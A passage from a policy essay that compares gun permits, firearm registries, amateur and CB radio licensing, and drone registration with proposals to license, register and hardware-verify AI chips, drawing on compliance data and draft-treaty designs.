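Doucette and colleagues studied hospital admissions for nonfatal gun injuries. Admissions were 35.7 percent higher than expected after Missouri's repeal and 32.3 percent lower after Maryland adopted permits in 2013. However, Maryland banned many assault weapons in the same law, and the data cover only the three years afterwards. They found no measurable change in Michigan, which in 2012 dropped the permit for purchases from dealers but kept it for private sales. The federal check already applied at dealers, so this result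 fits the idea that permits matter most in private sales.

### RAND's grade

The fifth edition of RAND's review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. Announcing it in January, RAND (2026) said it gives "increased confidence" that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides. RAND nonetheless grades this finding as "limited evidence", according to Napoletano. Andrew Morral, who co-directed the project, explains in Arnold Ventures' *Getting This Right Has Life or Death Implications* that "limited" is the weakest rating above "inconclusive". The higher grades are "moderate", which RAND gives to background checks by dealers, and "supportive".

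Other reviewers rate the evidence more highly. County Health Rankings finds "strong evidence" that licensing reduces gun homicide, and Degli Esposti and colleagues call the synthetic-control evidence compelling. The reviewers disagree largely about how much anyone can conclude from so few changes in the law. Degli Esposti and colleagues also found that one academic had co-authored seven of the 17 synthetic-control studies of gun policy in their review. Webster co-authored the papers by Rudolph, Hasegawa, Li and Doucette, so they are not four independent checks, though that is no reason to disbelieve them.

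*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* covers a longer period, 1976 to 2022, and associates permit laws with gun homicide rates about 18 percent lower. The paper warns that the causation could run in reverse, because states where gun homicide is already low or falling may be more likely to adopt permits. Permits probably save lives, but the size of the effect is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

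### Straw purchases

If the police refuse a dangerous person a permit, he can send someone else to buy the gun. In a straw purchase, an eligible person buys a gun for someone who is ineligible or wants to stay hidden. Since 2022, a federal statute has made this a separate crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, but to the dealer it looks like any other sale. Supporters of permits expect fewer partners and relatives to agree to buy guns for others if they first have to give the police their fingerprints.

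Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of crime guns that begin with a straw purchase. Doucette and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe straw purchases and other sales by private, unlicensed sellers as the most common sources for people barred from owning guns. In a 2016 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, 7 percent of prisoners who had carried a gun during their offense had bought it from a licensed dealer in their own name, while 43 percent had got it on the street or from the underground market. People who buy guns on the street usually can't say whether they were stolen or bought for resale. Federal firearms agents found straw purchasing in roughly two in five of the trafficking cases they investigated from 2017 to 2021, but they chose which cases to pursue, so that share may not hold for crime guns in general.

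Researchers also use gun traces as indirect evidence. Police can use the serial number of a gun recovered at a crime scene to find its first retail sale, and a short gap between that sale and the crime suggests a straw purchase. Li and colleagues found that after Missouri's repeal, the share of traced guns recovered within a year of purchase rose by 10 percentage points relative to the comparison states, or between 616 and 1,000 guns a year. The share of guns originally bought in Missouri also rose, by 11 points through 2013, but the result through 2019 was inconclusive. They suspect that a large police department stopped submitting trace requests after Ferguson.

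Forty percent of people with experience of Baltimore's underground gun market told researchers that guns had become harder to find after Maryland's 2013 law. This finding supports permits more than another homicide estimate would, because it shows the supply of guns changing as the theory behind permits predicts.

### The amateur radio license

Radio amateurs talk to one another and experiment with equipment on frequencies reserved for them. A badly run transmitter can drown out other people's signals over a wide area. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages civilian use of the American airwaves, therefore requires anyone who wants to run an amateur station to pass a written exam. The questions cover the rules, operating practice, electronics, antennas and safety, and they come from a published pool, so candidates can study every question in advance. Volunteers who already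 hold licenses give the exam, usually in teams of three.

There are three classes of license, and a ham who wants a higher one passes a further exam.

| Class | Exam | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 35 questions, 26 to pass | Use all amateur frequencies above 50 megahertz, which mostly carry over local distances, and small parts of the shortwave bands at up to 200 watts |
| General | 35 more, 26 to pass | Use most of the amateur shortwave spectrum, which can carry around the world, generally at up to 1,500 watts |
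| Amateur Extra | 50 more, 37 to pass | Use every amateur frequency |

An amateur radio license lasts ten years, and the holder can renew it without another exam. Applicants don't undergo a police check, although the application form asks about felony convictions. Anyone may buy and own an amateur transmitter and listen with it without a license, but an unlicensed person may speak over the air only while a license holder supervises.

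The FCC's Enforcement Bureau polices the bands with warning letters and fines, and it can seek to revoke a license or seize equipment. Hams give it a good deal of help. They must announce their call signs regularly, anyone with a receiver can hear an offender, and two or three people with directional antennas can locate a signal's source. Under an agreement with the FCC, the national hams' association runs a corps of volunteer monitors who collect evidence and refer serious cases to the agency. Hams have a strong motive to volunteer because interference spoils their own hobby.

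An exam does little to stop someone who knows the rules and ignores them. In 2022 the FCC proposed a $34,000 fine for a licensed amateur radio operator in Idaho who had transmitted without permission on a frequency that crews were using to fight a wildfire.

### The end of the Citizens Band license

Citizens Band (CB), a short-range radio service for the general public, once required a license too. An adult filled in a form, paid a fee and received a call sign, with no exam. After the oil crisis of 1973 brought fuel shortages and a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, truck drivers used CB to tell each other where to find diesel and where the police were waiting, and millions of motorists bought sets too.

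The FCC tried to make the license easier to get. It cut the fee from $20 to $4 in 1975 and later eliminated it. It also let new owners go on the air at once with a temporary call sign made from their initials and ZIP code. In January 1977 alone it received about a million applications. Many other people never applied, and used nicknames on the air that made them hard to identify. In 1982 Congress allowed the FCC to drop the individual license, in the same act that let it hand amateur exams over to volunteers. The FCC ended the requirement on April 28, 1983.

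The share of CB users who had a license is known only roughly. The FCC had more than ten million licenses on its books in the late 1970s, and estimates of the number of radios in use ran to twenty million or more. Because one license could cover several radios in a household, ten million licenses could have covered anywhere from half of twenty million radios to all of them. Any registry of graphics cards would also lack a reliable denominator for calculating compliance.

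The FCC kept its rules for CB equipment, whose few dozen manufacturers were easier to supervise than millions of drivers. Manufacturers still had to get their sets certified and limit their power to a few watts. In 1978 the commission had also acted against the sale of amplifiers that let users exceed that limit.

Amateur licensing survived the same decades, partly because there are far fewer hams, about three quarters of a million today, and partly because the license is useful to them. It gives a ham a call sign that other hams will answer and access to frequencies where an unlicensed operator would soon attract complaints. A CB license gave truckers no such benefit, since they could do all the same things without one.

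### What a chip license could screen for

Background checks can screen gun buyers because past violence helps predict future violence, and because court records show disqualifying events such as felony convictions and restraining orders. An agency that licensed chip owners could look for convictions for computer crime or smuggling, and for names on sanctions lists, but few of the people who might do serious harm with AI would have such a record.

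A background check on people buying graphics cards would also turn away far more harmless buyers than dangerous ones. Suppose ten million people applied each year, and 1,000 of them intended serious harm. If the check caught one in five of those and wrongly flagged one in 200 of everyone else, officials would stop 200 dangerous buyers and turn away about 50,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same problem because the harm is so rare among owners. Gun permits also inconvenience many harmless people, but they are meant to reduce gun homicide, which killed about 21,000 Americans in 2021, according to Doucette and colleagues.

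An exam would help prevent harms that come from ignorance. For example, a hobbyist might let an AI agent run unsupervised and find that it had broken into someone else's server, or she might leave her own machine open to thieves. A short course could teach people to avoid both mistakes. But anyone can make the same mistakes on rented hardware, so it would make more sense to require the exam for running certain software than for owning a card. An exam would do nothing useful against deliberate misuse. The researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat would have passed any exam on the subject, and studying for one would make a malicious owner slightly more capable.

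Most chip proposals aim to prevent the secret training of frontier models. Someone with eight cards could not train one, however skilled or malicious, because it takes tens of thousands. This favors tiered licenses, somewhat like the classes in amateur radio, with duties that increase with the owner's computing power. An owner below 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would start to require declarations, might need no license. A university laboratory above that threshold might need a basic license, and a company with a large data center might need a full one that depended on its security, ownership and customers.

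A background check becomes much more useful at that level, because the applicant is a company, officials can find out who controls it, and there are few enough applicants to examine each one properly. Export rules already work partly this way, since a Chinese company that wants H200s must show that it screens its own customers. An exam for the engineers in charge could also make sense, for the same reason that the United States licenses individual nuclear reactor operators.

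Regulators could also follow the amateur radio model by licensing the use of AI chips and leaving the hardware alone. The draft treaty does something similar, because its approvals for mid-sized training runs would apply regardless of who owned the chips. Unlicensed training is harder to detect than unlicensed broadcasting, however, since anyone within range can pick up an illegal radio transmission, while a training run in an apartment is hard to distinguish from an electric heater from outside. Inspectors could check training runs in a large data center, so licensing use is practical mainly where licensing ownership would be too.

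Chips are easier to license than guns in one respect. Li and colleagues point out that restoring Missouri's permit law might not help immediately, because the guns sold without permits would take time to leave circulation. A pistol can work for a century, but accelerators lose most of their value within several years as better ones appear, so a permit rule for new chips would soon cover most of the hardware that mattered.

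It would be much harder to find out whether a chip license worked than whether a gun permit does. Gun researchers have hundreds of homicides a year in Missouri alone, decades of records and several changes in the law to compare, and RAND still calls the evidence limited. A chip license would aim to prevent events that are very rare or have never happened, so the absence of a disaster would not show that the license was effective.

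### Licensing the student

Under a permit law for graphics cards, the student, who has no criminal record, would get her permit after perhaps a month. She could then buy eight cards or eighty, unless the law also set a limit, and her cards would be out of date by the time she had to renew the permit in five years. The permit requirement would matter most if she sold the cards to a stranger online, because she would have to check his permit before handing them over. If Michigan and Missouri are a guide, the law would have most of its effect on private sales like this, but officials would also find it hardest to enforce there.

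If the agency refused the student a license, her roommate could buy the cards. A straw buyer of guns has to hand the gun over, and police may later find it at a crime scene and trace it back to the buyer. The roommate could keep the cards in his bedroom and give the student a password. A finished model also carries no mark of the chips that trained it, so investigators would have no equivalent of a recovered gun with a serial number, which is the evidence Li and colleagues used to detect straw purchases in Missouri.

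Under the amateur radio model, she could buy the cards without asking anyone and would need a license only for training runs above a certain size, such as the draft treaty's lower limit, which her cards could reach in about two months. The exam would take a computer science student an evening or two. If the license only made legal what she could already do unnoticed, she would be in the same position as the CB driver in 1977, and many students would skip it. She would have more reason to take the exam if the license also gave her something she could not get at home, such as subsidized time on a large cluster, whose operator could then see what she was running.

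## Registering things people already own: firearm registries

A permit law governs future sales, but a registry also has to cover what people bought before the rule existed, or it will miss most of the items in circulation for years. Governments have several times required gun owners to declare lawfully bought guns. Estimates of the share that ended up on the register range from about 1 percent to about 90 percent.

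### New York and Connecticut

In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Within months Connecticut and New York widened their definitions of "assault weapon" and banned further sales. The term roughly means a semiautomatic gun with military-style features such as a protruding pistol grip. People who already owned such guns could keep them if they registered them with the state police, by the end of 2013 in Connecticut and by April 2014 in New York.

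New York officials refused to publish the results of the state's assault weapons registration until a court ordered them to, according to Hudson Valley One's *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (2016). The Trace's *Why the low turnout for New York's assault weapons registry* (2015) reports that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 guns. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, estimated that as many as one million guns met the law's definition of an assault weapon. If there were one million, the compliance rate was 4.4 percent. The association based its estimate on sales data and federal background checks, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Yorkers Defy Cuomo's SAFE Act*. The radio host who had sued for the figures put the total at 800,000 to one million. A gun advocate quoted in the Utica Observer-Dispatch's *SAFE Act under assault* (2015)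 put it at 2 to 4 million, which would mean a compliance rate of roughly 1 to 2 percent.

All these estimates come from opponents of the law, who wanted the rate to look low. But half of the guns could have been on the register only if New York, a state of nearly 20 million people, had fewer than 90,000 of them. Compliance was almost certainly poor, though the actual rate is unknown.

Estimates of the share of covered guns that owners registered in Connecticut differ enough to change the conclusion. The state police received 50,242 applications, according to BuzzFeed's *There are more than 50000 assault weapons in Connecticut*. Haar (2014), in *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*, reported that this was less than half of the guns covered and might be as little as 15 percent. The registration rate was 50 percent if owners left another 50,000 guns unregistered,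 for a total of about 100,000, but 14 percent if the total was 350,000, the industry's figure.

Sources differ on what the figure of 350,000 counts. Some reports use it for all the assault weapons in the state. Others use it for only the unregistered ones, which would lower the rate to about 12.5 percent. America's 1st Freedom's *Are The Wheels Coming Off In Connecticut?* uses it for the number of residents who owned such guns. If each of them owned as many as the average registrant in New York, about 1.9, the state had some 650,000 of these guns and the rate was 8 percent.

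The industry's method also appears to overestimate gun ownership. mikeb302000's blog post *How many large capacity magazines are there in Connecticut?* reproduces an earlier estimate, in which the association used Connecticut's share of national background checks to infer that residents owned about three million guns, including 372,000 rifles that used large-capacity magazines. That is nearly one gun for every resident, and not every background check leads to a sale. If the association reached 350,000 in a similar way, the true rate was probably well above 14 percent.

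Registration rates have also been low outside these two states. Reason's *Take a Grain of Salt With Those "Long" Connecticut Gun Registration Lines* cites the Austrian criminologist Franz Csaszar, who estimated that Germans registered 3.2 million of 17 to 20 million guns in 1972, and Austrians perhaps a quarter to a third of theirs in 1996. Californians had registered only about 7,000 of an estimated 300,000 assault weapons when their deadline passed in 1990. The Trace reports that California's register later grew to about 145,000, though the law by then covered more types of gun.

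### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 required every gun owner to get a license and then register their rifles and shotguns. Handguns already had to be registered. By the mid-2000s, the combined register held about seven million guns. A government survey in 2001 had put the national total at just under eight million, so the registration rate was close to 90 percent. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, later estimated that Canadian civilians owned 12.7 million guns in 2017. Using that total gives a registration rate of 55 percent, which is too low because the total includes guns people bought after the registry closed.

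Canada's government had told Parliament that the program would cost taxpayers C$2 million after owners' fees. In 2002 the Auditor General reported that the cost would pass C$1 billion by 2004–05, and a later audit put the net cost up to March 2005 at C$946 million. That money paid for licensing owners as well as registering guns. Parliament abolished the long-gun registry in 2012 and had its records destroyed.

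Those records would have been useful eight years later, when the government began banning what it calls assault-style firearms, eventually about 2,500 models. AR-15 owners were still on a register because the law had always treated that rifle more strictly, but officials no longer knew who owned many of the other models. They still knew who held a gun license, and the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it would notify every license holder on January 19, 2026, when a compensation program for individuals opened.

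By the end of March, 37,869 owners had declared more than 67,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). Late entries brought the total above 68,000. CFJC Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026) reported that officials had set aside almost C$250 million for about 136,000 guns. Owners therefore declared about half the number the government expected. The ministry's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026), published in June, gives a higher figure of 142,000 guns "declared, collected, or destroyed", but more than half of those came from businesses, so it isn't comparable with the estimate of 136,000.

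Declaring a gun is also different from handing it in. Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) reported in October that owners had handed in 41 percent of banned guns.

### New Zealand

New Zealand opened its registry on June 24, 2023, and gave license holders five years to list their guns, free of charge. But anyone who buys a gun must register it within 30 days, along with every other gun they own, according to Inside Government.

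The share of New Zealand's firearms license holders on the register reached 20 percent after a year and 50 percent in November 2025. By June 2026 it was 63 percent, or 138,115 of 219,955 people, according to New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026). The Firearms Safety Authority (2025) reported that fewer than a third of those who had registered by November 2025 had done so unprompted. The others had bought a gun or done something else that required them to register. A gun dealer told RNZ (2024) that many owners were putting off registering for as long as they could. The law lets them wait until 2028.

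New Zealand knows exactly how many people hold firearm licenses, but not how many guns they own. Registrants have listed 683,435 guns, and the police project 1.1 million by mid-2028. That is roughly the total if the remaining license holders own about five guns each, like those already registered. The total would be higher if collectors with more guns to declare are waiting until last, as they may be. The count of license holders also excludes people who own guns without a license.

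| Scheme | On the register or declared | Estimated total | Who made the estimate | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, assault weapons | 44,485 guns | 800,000 to 4 million | Gun industry and gun advocates | 1 to 6 percent |
| Connecticut, assault weapons | About 50,000 guns | 100,000 to 350,000 | Press and gun industry | 14 to 50 percent |
| Canada, all guns, mid-2000s | About 7 million guns | 8 to 12.7 million | Government survey; Small Arms Survey | 55 to 90 percent |
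| New Zealand, June 2026 | 138,115 owners | 219,955 owners | Police license records | 63 percent, with two years left |
| Canada, banned guns held by individuals, 2026 | About 68,000 guns | 136,000 | Federal officials | 50 percent |

### Why some owners register

Prior licensing explains more of the table than any other factor. Canada and New Zealand had lists of gun owners and could write to each owner. License holders also have to deal with the authorities again when they renew or buy another gun, and they can lose their licenses. Most New Yorkers outside New York City needed no license for a rifle, so the state had no such list. In Connecticut, the head of a gun advocacy group said many people didn't know about the law, according to Newser's *Why Conn. assault weapon owners may now be felons*.

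Penalties seem to matter less. Failure to register was a felony in Connecticut, but *New Gun Law Poses New Questions About Those Who Break It* (Cohen, 2014) reported that officials had no way to identify the offenders and no plans to round them up. Many sheriffs in upstate New York said publicly that they would not enforce their state's law. Canada threatens owners of banned guns with prosecution, but it has repeatedly extended their amnesty. The current one runs until 90 days after a Supreme Court ruling that is not expected before mid-2027, according to the Government of Yukon's *Yukon Government reminds Yukoners federal firearms amnesty extends beyond October 30* (2026). Owners who wait in the hope that the court will strike down the ban lose their chance of compensation, but they don't yet risk a conviction.

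The effect of payment is harder to isolate, because governments usually pay people to give up a gun, which is a bigger request than asking them to register it. Canada offered money to licensed owners, who reported about half as many guns as it expected. The Australian state of New South Wales began paying license holders up to A$1,000 a gun in November 2026, after the mass shooting at Bondi Beach. In the first month they handed in 1,949 guns and applied to hand in 8,946 more, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The first month is a poor guide to the final total, which could reach hundreds of thousands, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026).

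Many owners fear that a government that knows where their guns are will one day confiscate them. GBH's *Flouting the law, some New Yorkers won't register guns* (2015) describes that belief among the law's critics, though the owner it interviewed said he saw no need to register and his friends had told him not to bother. The American Spectator's *Connecticut* quotes the Hartford Courant's view that ignorance explained some of the lawbreaking there but most of it was intentional. A representative survey of people who didn't register would be better evidence than these interviews and impressions, but such people have good reason not to answer one.

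The fear has some basis. When Canada banned the AR-15 in 2020, the owners who had registered their rifles were the easiest to find. In Connecticut, registered owners kept their guns but could no longer sell most of them to anyone else in the state, as Giffords' *Assault weapons in Connecticut* notes. To win owners' trust, New Zealand's government moved gun licensing from the police to a separate regulator in September 2026. The responsible minister argued in the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026) that people comply more readily with a regulator they trust. It is too early to see an effect on registrations.

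### A census of AI chips

Nobody licenses the owners of AI chips, but a government would have the sellers' records, which New York lacked. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine how countries could police an AI agreement using chips with a tamper-resistant processor that verifies or restricts how the chips are used. Large numbers of existing chips lack that processor, so Aarne and Petrie propose a "census" based on the makers' records. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of data-center chips and already keep records for export control.

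The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on the same advantage. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, then compare them with owners' declarations. If New York's police had held such records for rifles, they could have written to the buyers and calculated a compliance rate without relying on the gun industry's estimate.

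Sales records identify only the first buyer, so the treaty would also require countries to track chips after they are sold. Countries would update their registers of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved the chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified that it had been destroyed, so that owners couldn't report working chips as scrap and then sell them.

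Owners who don't declare their chips are harder to find when their clusters are smaller. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect finding a site to be quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 H100-equivalents as the declaration threshold partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce.

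Because ownership of computing capacity is concentrated, a chip registry could do well even if small owners complied as poorly as New York's gun owners. If large companies held 95 percent of the world's capacity and registered all of it, the registry would cover 95 percent even if nobody else complied. That would be an excellent result for a gun registry. But 5 percent of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents is 750,000, enough to repeat GPT-4's training run in about half a day if someone could gather them in one place. For this reason, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. A chip registry therefore needs a higher compliance rate than a gun registry, and its operators also need to know whether the missing chips are scattered or together.

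The short useful life of chips helps a registry, just as it would help a permit law. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, today's chips would make up only an eighth of it in three years, even if none failed. Scher and colleagues still want existing chips registered, because someone can train a dangerous model in an old data center no matter how many newer ones there are.

### Cards already sold

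Gaming cards share only one of these advantages, a limited life. Manufacturers sell tens of millions a year, many of them inside ready-made computers, and owners resell them online without reporting the sale. There is no list of owners to write to. If 100 million cards were in use and owners complied at the same rate as New Zealand's license holders have so far, 37 million cards would be missing from the register.

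Aarne and Petrie consider whether governments could add controls to powerful consumer cards if even small amounts of computing power turned out to be dangerous. They conclude that recalling the cards already sold would probably be impractical. Restrictions on new cards would then do little to hamper a malicious buyer, who could use one of the many uncontrolled cards still in circulation. They would probably exempt consumer cards and watch for anyone who stockpiles them, for example by asking distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. The duty would fall on distributors, and a person with one gaming card would not have to do anything.

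Their argument weakens somewhat over time, since old cards wear out and fall further behind the newest hardware. But a card that still runs can do more each year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues warn that if this continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason their treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms.

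For data-center chips, by contrast, Aarne and Petrie favor a low registration threshold. They reason that the registry would cost little and would make it much easier to extend further oversight to those chips later. Gun owners who refuse to register also say that a registry makes further oversight easier. A cloud company with shareholders and auditors will probably register anyway, but a hobbyist who read Aarne and Petrie's argument might not. A legislature that wants small owners to register could specify in law how officials may use the register, though Canada's experience suggests that owners would have reason to doubt that such a promise would last.

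### Paying owners to move their chips

The draft treaty's counterpart to a gun buyback is a set of storage and compensation programs. A government could buy chips and put them in a monitored data center, or owners could retain ownership but house their chips in such a facility, perhaps in return for subsidized electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think these programs could account for a large fraction of the chips a country needs to bring under monitoring.

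Under the storage option, a university laboratory could still use its accelerators over a network from another building, as cloud customers do, whereas a hunter gets little use from a rifle in a police armory. The laboratory would lose some convenience and privacy but keep most of the accelerators' value. Accelerator owners should therefore be more willing to cooperate than Canadians who are compensated only if they give up their rifles or have them permanently disabled.

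Compensation would cost far more per chip than per gun. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a laboratory with 100 of them would be owed $3.1 million. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government use its power to take property, and the Fifth Amendment would oblige it to pay for any chips it took. Canada's constitution does not guarantee compensation, and the Government of Canada's *Firearms Buyback Program* says that payment depends on available funds. In *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* (Dhaliwal, 2026), the president of a Canadian gun-rights group says he expects the government to end the program without paying owners who have held out.

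Even if owners were paid, the law would still have to require them to declare their chips. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary programs can't provide enough assurance, because some owners will refuse and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Canada likewise lets a gun owner decline payment but still requires him to get rid of the gun.

The price would also need frequent revision. If a given amount of computing power gets about 30 percent cheaper each year, an H100 initially worth $31,000 would be worth about $15,000 after two years. A government that still paid the original price would give owners enough to buy two equally powerful chips for each one they sold. Unless it also tracked new sales, the total amount of unmonitored computing power could increase. Adjusting the price to follow the market would avoid this and give owners a reason to sell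 early.

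## Devices that identify themselves: drones and AI chips

A registry goes out of date whenever an owner sells or moves an item without reporting it. Electronic devices can do some of that reporting automatically. American law already requires most drones to broadcast an identity number and their position in flight. Engineers have designed AI chips that could prove roughly where they are, or that would slow down without a regularly renewed digital key.

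### The drone register

In 2015 the FAA expected Americans to buy 1.6 million drones for recreation, about half of them in the last three months of the year. Few of the buyers knew any aviation rules. According to the FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), the agency received 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014, and such reports had more than doubled since February 2015.

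The FAA's drone registration rule took effect on December 21, 2015. It covered drones flown outdoors that weighed more than 250 grams but less than 55 pounds. Hobbyists aged 13 or older gave a name, a postal address and an email address on a website, paid $5, and marked the resulting number on every drone they owned. One registration covered all of a hobbyist's drones for three years. Commercial operators paid $5 for each drone and also gave its model. The FAA wanted to be able to trace a drone after an accident and to teach new owners the rules when they signed up.

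John Taylor, a model-aircraft hobbyist, challenged the registration rule in court. In 2012 Congress had told the FAA that it "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The agency replied that the law had always required aircraft to be registered, and that it was only ending its leniency toward models. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (Kavanaugh, 2017), a federal appeals court sided with Taylor and struck the rule down for hobbyists. The court pointed out that the FAA had never before applied the old law to models, and that under the new rule people who had never had to deal with the agency could face up to three years in prison. It left Congress to decide whether registration was a good idea.

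Congress restored the rule later that year in the annual defense act, as *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Garland, 2018) records. The Commerce Department could face a similar challenge if it used its export powers, which cover shipments abroad, to register AI chips inside the United States. It would probably need a new statute first.

About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by the time of the 2017 ruling, according to *That Won't Fly*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. Dividing that number by the 1.6 million drones in the FAA's sales estimate gives 48 percent, but this isn't a compliance rate, because one hobbyist can own several drones, some own only toys too light to require registration, and shops kept selling drones throughout 2016.

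The FAA later put the fleet at the end of 2022 at 1.69 million recreational and 727,000 commercial drones, according to *Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FAA based those figures on registrations, so they are little help in working out how many owners never registered.

### Remote ID

People on the ground cannot read a number on the side of a drone 300 feet up, so in January 2021 the FAA issued a rule on Remote ID, which it describes as a digital license plate. A drone with built-in Remote ID uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to transmit its serial number, position, altitude and speed, as well as the pilot's position. The owner of an older drone can attach a small transmitter, which sends the takeoff point instead of the pilot's position, or fly without one at approved sites.

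People nearby can pick up a drone's Remote ID signal on a phone, but the FAA doesn't generally let the public match the number to a name. The agency had also proposed that drones report over the cellular network to central services, but it dropped that idea in the final rule and admitted that it had not foreseen many of the difficulties. So Remote ID leaves no central log of flights unless someone installs receivers and records the signals.

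Manufacturers had to build Remote ID into new drones from September 2022, and pilots had to comply a year later. The FAA then gave pilots six more months, because it recognized that many would find the deadline difficult or impossible to meet.

GAO's audit found that police could make little use of the signals. Local forces knew very little about Remote ID, and an officer who picked up a drone's number had to ask an FAA agent who owned it. In January 2024 the whole country had 25 of these agents, who also worked on drug smuggling. They usually answered within 48 hours, by which time the drone and its pilot would be gone. All seven law enforcement agencies the auditors asked said relying on these agents would significantly delay a response.

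The FAA has since fixed part of the problem. GAO reports in its updates to the audit that by January 2026 the agency had built a system that lets authorized users look up registrations directly, and in March it demonstrated an application for police. The Department of Homeland Security expected to finish its own app by August 2025, but GAO still lists the related recommendation as open. The FAA also made legal action its default response to some violations by pilots in 2026, with fines of up to $75,000 per violation, according to Autonomy Global's *Hammer and Nails*.

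It is still unclear how many drones broadcast Remote ID as they should. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, has studied drone traffic with a network of 166 sensors at 64 locations, according to DroneXL (2026). *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that ASSURE's first study with these sensors used 4.6 million data points from more than 6,000 flights. But the sensors detect Remote ID signals, so they miss any drone that isn't transmitting them. To calculate a compliance rate, researchers would also have to count those drones, for example with radar. ASSURE is now combining its detections with registration records, surveys and other surveillance data to study compliance.

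The detections show how much compliance with the broadcast rule depends on one manufacturer. The Chinese company DJI made more than 96 percent of the drones in ASSURE's latest data, according to Unmanned Airspace, while DroneXL puts its share of sales at 76 to 90 percent. The difference may be because other companies' drones fly less often or because more of them fly without broadcasting. Once DJI had built in the transmitter, its customers could comply by switching on their drones, though they still had to register themselves.

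The European Union applies a different test to light drones. Since the end of 2020, an operator has had to register if a drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if a lighter one has a camera and isn't a toy. A hobbyist flying a 249-gram camera drone therefore has to register in France but not in the United States. Since 2024, most drones with an EU class label have also had to broadcast the operator's registration number. The camera test covers a risk to privacy that has little to do with weight. A chip rule could likewise be based on how fast a chip connects to others as well as how fast it calculates.

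### How a chip could prove where it is

A drone works out its position from satellite signals and broadcasts it. The FAA doesn't require a cryptographic signature on the broadcast, so someone with a cheap transmitter can fake the signal of a drone that doesn't exist. A regulator checking on smuggled AI chips would need better evidence, because the chips' owner may be trying to deceive the regulator.

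*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that relies on timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number. The chip signs it with its unique private key and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures how long the answer took.

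No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometers away, because the signal has to travel out and back in that time. Suppose an exporter has a license to send a chip to Singapore, and a server there gets an answer from the chip in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 kilometers of the server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds.

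A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. A regulator could treat any chip that might be in a forbidden country as if it were there, but this would penalize honest owners with poor connections.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports critics' concern that owners could fool such checks with virtual private networks, proxies or artificial delays. These methods work against systems that guess a device's location from its internet address, but not against checks that time a chip's response, because each one delays the response and makes the chip seem farther away.

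A private fiber line is a more serious threat. Internet traffic takes indirect routes, so a server can estimate a chip's location more precisely by assuming that signals travel well below the speed of light. An owner with an unusually direct line could then make a chip look closer than it is. Assuming the full speed of light prevents this but enlarges the search area.

The most dangerous attack is to copy the key out of the chip. An owner who managed this could put the key in another device in Singapore, let that device answer the challenges, and run the real chip in Shanghai. The method depends on keys that owners can't read, even with laboratory equipment.

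The checks would be cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. CSIS estimates that a larger network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus up to $1 million for the software. Even the higher figure is small compared with the $500 million or more that CSIS says it costs to design a leading AI chip.

### A chip that needs a renewable key

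Offline licensing goes further, because it controls whether a chip works at all. The license is a digital file that the chip reads, separate from any permit to own or export the chip. The file allows a certain amount of computation, which a meter inside the chip counts down. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its operator loads a new file. The scheme is called "offline" because the operator can do this without connecting the chip to the internet.

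For example, a regulator could license an H100 for 10^22 operations. At its full rated speed on 8-bit numbers, the chip would use up that allowance in about 58 days. In one design that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance, so the next 10^22 operations would take 16 years. A thief or smuggler would get at most two months of full-speed use, and the chip would slow down without anyone having to find it or send it a command.

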